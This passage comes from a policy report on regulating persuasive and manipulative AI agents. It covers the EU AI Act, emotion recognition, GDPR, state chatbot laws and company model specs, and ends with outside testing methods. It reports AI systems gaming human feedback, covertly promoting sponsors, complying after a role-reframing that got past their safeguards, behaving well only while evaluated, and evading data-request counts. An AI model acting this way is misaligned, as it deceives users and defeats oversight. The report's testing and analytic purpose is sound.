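3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

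The ban can apply even if the manipulation is unintended. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It adds that a system can also learn them by gaming human feedback. The ban could therefore apply to a chatbot like the one that learned to encourage drug use from simulated thumbs-up ratings. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

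The harm condition excludes much more. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban does not cover a companion app whose human-like design keeps users more engaged, as long as the app is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban probably would not cover a companion that delays a goodbye by a minute or two either. A second ban in Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it has the same harm condition.

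The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It adds bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and leaves the ban on manipulation unchanged. The text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### An agent with a hidden sponsor

Suppose a shop's agent advises customers on all its products while secretly promoting a sponsor's product. The first condition clearly holds, because the shop is using an AI system.

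The second is arguable. The European Commission accepts that advertising is not manipulative "in itself", even when AI adapts it to a customer's preferences. But it says lawful persuasion is open about the system's objectives, which this agent hides. The chatbot in the e-book experiment seldom told outright lies, so a case against a similar agent would have to rely on the hidden sponsorship and the slanted descriptions of rival books.

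The e-book experiment is strong evidence for one part of the third condition, that such an agent changes people's decisions. The other part, that it impairs their ability to make an informed decision, is less clear. In the Commission's view, an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour, and the readers in the experiment didn't know about the sponsor. The shop could reply that most readers kept their choice after learning about the sponsorship, and that the chatbot with labels sold almost as many sponsored books. That reply could hurt the shop's case, because the ban also covers influence that people know about but can't resist.

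Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the product. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each person must still be significant. Selling a million people a slightly disappointing novel would therefore not be enough, but selling someone a loan they cannot afford probably would. The answer is unclear for a phone that costs €150 more than an equally good rival, and it might differ if the customer has very little money.

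Consumer law has no such threshold. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority need only show that a misleading practice is likely to make the average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have. The Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead because of how a seller presents it. An agent that mentions only the rivals' weaknesses fits that description, so consumer law is the stronger safeguard against a hidden sponsor of cheap products.

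### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design their agents so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities will do most of the enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

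The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) apply this duty to voice assistants, chatbots and companions, whether the exchange is a single question or a long conversation. Software that gives simple rule-based replies doesn't count as AI, so a program like ELIZA might be exempt even though people confided in it. One prominent notice is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions isn't, nor is just calling the software an "assistant". Companions, agents that talk to children, and agents that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat the notice.

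This duty deals with impersonation but offers little protection against persuasion or questioning, because both can work on people who know they are talking to a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was, and a chatbot that openly argued about basic income still changed people's minds.

The Commission also expects AI agents that make bookings, purchases or contracts to disclose whom they are acting for. In the example, the agent acts for the shop, so this disclosure would not reveal the sponsor that paid the shop. The evidence for "Sponsored" labels, which had little effect in the e-book experiment, is weaker than the evidence for requiring agents to disclose that they are trying to persuade the user.

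### Software that reads emotions

The AI Act also bans software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, but only at work and in education, so the ban doesn't cover a shop that analyses its customers' voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers were concerned about employers' and schools' power over people, and about how unreliable the software is. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety uses.

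The Act treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Until then, the main protection in the Act is a duty to tell people that such software is in use. The European Commission says the notice doesn't have to explain the software's purpose. A customer might therefore learn that an agent is analysing their voice but not that it is using the results to time a sales pitch.

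One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is secretly reading customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But the ban on manipulation would apply to this only if the harm were significant.

Data-protection law can go further. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the practice violated the rights of customers and employees, and it didn't have to classify the recordings as biometric data to reach that finding.

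None of the emotion-recognition rules in the AI Act cover what an agent infers from typed words, such as "I can't afford it".

### Rosenberg's proposed ban

In his 2023 paper, Rosenberg urged regulators to consider a ban on "closing the loop" around people to persuade them. For example, he suggested barring platforms from tracking users' emotional reactions through their voices, faces or other biometric signals. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he proposed a broader rule that would also stop an AI system from using people's verbal reactions to persuade them.

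The narrower rule would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether an app analyses voices or uses a camera. But the only direct evidence that sensing a user's body makes an agent more persuasive comes from an experiment with 96 conversations.

The broader rule would be hard to distinguish from a ban on conversation. If a customer complains about petrol prices and a carmaker's agent responds with the car's fuel economy, the agent has used the customer's verbal reaction to persuade, but it has also answered the customer. To obey the rule, it might have to ignore the complaint and keep praising the engine. The rule would also forbid the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, because the model responded to each person's stated reasons.

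Lawmakers could instead target software that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies, like the reward model in the British persuasion experiments. A law could prohibit companies from using this method to select replies or train models for a sponsor, and inspectors could look for the reward model and its training data. But such a law would miss an agent whose only instruction to promote a product is a sentence in its system prompt. The method also made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, so banning it might not achieve much.

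Rosenberg's more recent idea of banning all conversational advertising would avoid this difficulty, because authorities could look for a payment instead of judging each reply. It would also ban openly labelled agents that answer questions about a company's products, which some customers may find useful.

### Personal data and control over memory

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, to collect only what that purpose needs, and not to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If a man mentions a nut allergy while asking for a cake recipe, the company can't freely use that information to sell him insurance. Health data has extra protection, and using it often requires explicit consent. He can also ask the company to erase his data, with some exceptions, and can object at any time to its use for direct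 marketing.

These rules apply directly to data-collecting chatbots like those Zhan and colleagues built. To enforce the rules, an authority would have to examine the system prompt and the company's records, or count how often the agent asks for information it doesn't need.

Companies also let users view, delete or turn off an assistant's memory, and ChatGPT has a separate setting for personalized advertising. The opt-outs for older voice assistants worked when researchers tested them, but nobody has reported a comparable test of the newer assistants' memory controls.

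Memory controls can't stop an agent from learning about someone during the current conversation, as the e-book chatbots did, or from inferring a deleted fact again from other chats.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the companion must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

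SB 243 exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The exemption covers most command-response assistants, but a speaker with persistent memory and a friendly personality might not qualify.

In September 2026, California passed another law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents and could be liable if it fails to act. OpenAI supported the law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that California will require developers to assess the risks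 to children and submit to independent audits.

New York already required AI companions to remind users that the companion is not human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. On October 28, 2026, the governor signed a law that bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for people under 18, starting on January 1, 2027. The categories include simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

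Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the law covers AI systems that hold an ongoing conversation and adapt to the user, even if nobody markets them as companions. A customer-service chatbot is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The restrictions also protect anyone whose age the company has not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

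Companies therefore have to check adults' ages too, or give them the version for children. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer at least one way to verify age that doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

Some of the banned features closely match the tactics that companion apps use when someone says goodbye. But the most effective tactic, hinting that the companion had one more thing to say, worked through curiosity, so a ban on simulated emotions alone might miss it. The ban on flattery could also affect ordinary assistants, and regulators will need to distinguish flattery from tact. The law has not taken effect, so there is no evidence yet on whether it protects children.

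The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and use what people tell their chatbots. The FTC can issue such orders for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' responses could show whether they deliberately train companions to keep people talking, which outside researchers can't determine.

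Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned the states against regulating it. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### What companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave, and use those rules in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that "bypass someone's rational agency". Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they "cannot actively turn Claude against user interests". A hotel chain could therefore have Claude discuss only its own hotels, but could not have it invent a shortage of rooms to hurry a customer.

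OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, prohibits the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". A sponsor's agenda is not the assistant's own, and it would reach the model as an instruction from the business, whose instructions generally outrank the user's. The Model Spec's rule against misleading users is a default that a business can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI's separate restrictions on what businesses may do with its models also protect users.

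Published rules let outsiders check a model's behaviour against them, but they don't guarantee that the model will comply. In the e-book experiment, both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 secretly promoted sponsored books when their system prompts told them to. Claude Opus 4.5 came out before the constitution, and two of the three prompts claimed that the participants had consented to deception, so this was not a fair test of the current rules. It does show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what a business tells it about its users.

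Zhan and colleagues also got around models' safeguards by changing the wording of the system prompt. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal information, but complied when the prompt gave them a role such as "investigator" or "detective" and described the task as building a profile. The researchers point out that people can build chatbots with only a system prompt on platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which had more than three million of them. Users can't see these prompts, but the company that runs the platform could check them for such instructions.

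### How an outsider could test an agent

Outsiders can run useful tests with ordinary accounts, but some questions can be answered only with a company's help.

| Test | With ordinary accounts | With the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Matched conversations | Compare replies to accounts with different histories | Rerun a conversation with and without the stored memory |
| Hidden sponsor | Compare recommendations when a brand is paying and when it is not | Read the system prompt and advertising contracts, and switch sponsorship on and off at random |
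| Unneeded questions | Count them in scripted conversations | Count them across real conversations |

A tester could run matched conversations, using two sets of accounts to ask for the same financial advice in the same words. Beforehand, the tester would tell the agent that the users in one set check everything for themselves and that those in the other always follow its suggestions. If the agent recommends an expensive product more often to the second set, it may be exploiting what it remembers.

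Each conversation needs many repetitions because a model's replies vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations. If the agent recommends the product to 20% of the independent users and 30% of the trusting ones, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 in each set.

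The tester also has to choose the profiles deliberately. If only 2% of users are easily swayed, as in the simulated-feedback experiment, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the sample did include some, an average over all 100 would hide the problem.

Testing through a developer API is cheaper and lets the tester control the text the model receives. But three of the four assistants in one comparison flattered users more in their apps than through their APIs, so tests should include the apps people use.

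**Hidden-sponsor trials.** Testers could have a small manufacturer buy advertising in randomly chosen weeks and compare how often the agent recommends its product in weeks with and without advertising, rather than just comparing recommendations before and after a brand starts advertising. This needs an advertising budget but no access to the systems of the company that runs the agent. It would detect only influence that comes with ordinary advertising, not a private agreement between that company and a large sponsor.

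Researchers need human participants and control over the agent to measure its effect on customers, so the e-book researchers built their own shop. A future trial could also test a page with fixed descriptions as slanted and as long as the chatbot's, a comparison their study lacked.

The European Commission says that an agent developed and used only for scientific research doesn't have to disclose that it is AI, though ethical standards and data-protection law still apply. The EU AI Act's separate exemption for testing before a product goes on the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to test an agent on its customers.

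**Unneeded personal questions.** Before reading any transcripts, the testers list the facts that a request requires. They then calculate

$$\text{unneeded share} = \frac{|Q \setminus U|}{|Q|}$$

where $Q$ is the set of facts the agent asked for and $U$ is the list of required ones. If an agent that is booking a table asks about the day, the party size, allergies, the user's job and the user's income, and the first three are on the list, the unneeded share is 2/5, or 40%. Two people should make the lists independently, since they may disagree about whether a restaurant needs to know that the dinner is for a birthday.

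Testers can use scripted conversations to measure how often an agent asks for personal information, but to find out what people would disclose, they need volunteers and an ordinary version of the agent for comparison. Zhan and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 39 people for each of their 12 chatbots to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference among them. By the same standard, comparing two chatbots would take about 210 people in total. Zhan and colleagues ran open models on their university's computers for ethical reasons, whereas volunteers who tested a commercial agent would be giving their personal information to its owner.

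If a test counts requests for personal facts, an agent could keep its count low by asking about someone's commute instead of their address. Testers could check for this by having another model guess personal facts from the full transcript and from a copy without the agent's questions and the user's answers to them, then comparing its accuracy.

An agent may also behave better when it detects a test. As an example of deception, the European Commission describes a system that learns to recognize an evaluation, stops its undesirable behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Testers should therefore use accounts with ordinary histories, spread their questions over weeks, and not tell the company which accounts are theirs.
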